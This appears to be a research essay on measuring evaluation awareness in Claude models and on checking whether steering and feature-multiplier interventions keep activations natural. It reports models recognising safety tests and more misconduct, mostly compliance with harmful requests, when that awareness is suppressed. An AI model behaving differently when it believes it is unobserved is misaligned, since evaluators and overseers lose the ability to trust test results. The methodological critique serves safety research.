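To use realistic prompts as a control, researchers need to know whether the model still recognises them as tests. A natural language autoencoder might help them find out. It uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. According to *Claude knows when you're testing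 it*, an online account of this work, the descriptions showed unspoken test awareness in 16–26% of safety-test transcripts and under 1% of real users' conversations. Making the prompts more realistic lowered this signal, and steering moved it in the expected direction.

That last result shows that steering changes the representation it targets. The description covers only the activation, so the result doesn't show whether later layers respond to it normally.

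### Results from newer models

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 and some later models. The essay *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case* reports that suppression increased misconduct in Opus 4.6, most of all cooperation with human misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same pattern and reports little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

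In the Sonnet 4.5 audits, too, the extra misconduct was mostly passive compliance. This pattern makes it less likely that the model has hidden goals it pursues once it thinks nobody is testing it. It doesn't distinguish the two explanations, though, since a model might comply more readily with a harmful request either because it no longer suspects a test or because it has become worse at noticing harm.

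In June 2026, Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 5 that test awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects". It later reported that, by its own scoring, an internal recognition of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the Mythos 5.2 system card, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% comes from a judge model's reading of internal signals, so it can't replace an experiment that changes the awareness and measures the resulting behaviour.

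### Features multiplied by 15

The problem of strength is more acute in Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work. Circuit tracing rewrites much of a model's computation in terms of sparse features and draws a graph of which features influence which. Researchers test the graph by changing a feature and checking whether later features and the output respond as predicted. Grant and colleagues point out that in some of these experiments the multiplier applied to the feature was as high as 15.

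One possible reason such strengths are needed is that no single feature controls the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) cites the circuit-tracing papers for the finding that behaviour typically comes from many overlapping heuristics. Suppose the right answer leads by 6 logits and one feature adds 1 logit to its rival. Doubling the feature reduces the lead to 5, and the rival wins only once the feature exceeds seven times its normal value. The flipped answer confirms that the feature can promote the rival, but the feature normally contributes only 1 logit.

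Whether multiplying a feature's value produces an unnatural state depends on the original value as well as the multiplier. If the feature reaches values up to 5 on other text, multiplying 0.2 by 15 gives 3, which is within that range, while multiplying 4 by 15 gives 60, which is far outside it. Even a value of 3 may never occur together with the prompt's other activations.

Trying a range of multipliers would help explain the effect of a large one. If the logit difference changes in proportion to the multiplier, starting from small values, the large multiplier probably exaggerates an effect that the feature normally has. If the logit difference stays flat until the multiplier reaches 10 and then jumps, the intervention may have activated a hidden pathway. The logit difference is a better measure than the answer itself, which can flip suddenly even when the logits change smoothly.

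### Checking how far the activations moved

Kumaran and colleagues reported checking whether their interventions stayed close to natural activations. They studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, rates its confidence in an answer it has already given. They argue that the model computes its confidence while processing the answer, stores it at the newline that follows, and retrieves it when prompted for a rating.

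To steer the rating, they took the average activation on 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average on 25 rated "No chance". They scaled this vector to 3% of the residual stream's length and multiplied it by 2 or 5. Adding the vector at the newline raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. Doing the same at the next token had no effect.

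They then compared each changed activation with the original by cosine similarity and by the ratio of their lengths. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with one another over 3,000 trials. These are the results for layer 25:

| Intervention | Cosine at the newline | Cosine at the next token | Length ratio at the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.96–1.04 |
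| Steering, strength 5 | 0.992–0.994 | 0.993–0.995 | 0.91–1.10 |
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Natural pairs, 5th to 95th percentile | 0.998–1.000 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.90–1.10 |

In Kumaran and colleagues' own figures, the cosines for steering at strength 5 fall below the 5th percentile for natural pairs at both positions. This means that the steering changed the activation's direction by more than the difference in direction within 95% of natural pairs. That contradicts their conclusion that all the interventions stayed well within the natural range, although the weaker steering did stay within it.

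A cosine above 0.99 is also weak evidence that an activation is still natural, because almost any two natural activations at this position have a cosine of at least 0.998. They presumably share a large component that hides their differences. Suppose two natural activations are (100, 3, 0) and (100, −3, 0), where the second number encodes confidence and the third is always zero. Their cosine is 0.9982. Changing the first activation to (100, 3, 6) also gives a cosine of 0.9982, with a length ratio of 1.002, even though no input produces a 6 there. The check therefore can't distinguish an ordinary change in confidence from a change in a direction in which natural activations never vary.

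In the real model, for example, mean ablation easily passes the distance check, but Kumaran and colleagues themselves say that the average of high- and low-confidence activations doesn't represent medium confidence. Liu and Chen had already shown with planted pathways that distance is a poor way to detect patches that work by the wrong mechanism.

Similar shifts at the next token, the control position, had no effect. This shows, as the distances can't, that not every change of this size disrupts the rating. But later layers may take little information about confidence from that token, in which case even a very unnatural activation there would not affect the rating. Random shifts of the same length at the newline itself would be a stronger control.

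The best evidence against mere disruption comes from swapping activations between questions. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the newline's entire activation at one layer with its activation from another question, the donor. The rating moved towards the donor's when the two questions had different confidence levels, but the swap caused only a baseline disturbance when their confidence was similar. Both swaps put the newline's activation with the wrong question's text, so that mismatch alone can't explain why the rating followed the donor. The inserted activation also came from a real input, although its combination with the rest of the prompt did not.

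A similar design could test how test awareness affects misconduct. Researchers would replace activations in an obvious test with activations from either a realistic scenario or another obvious test, and compare the rates of misconduct. This experiment would be harder to carry out, because signs of a test are spread over long prompts and a swap at one position might do very little. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, mean-ablating the newline had no effect on the confidence rating, probably because the reasoning before the answer carried the same information. Swapping many positions at once would overcome that redundancy but also bring in more of the other scenario's content.
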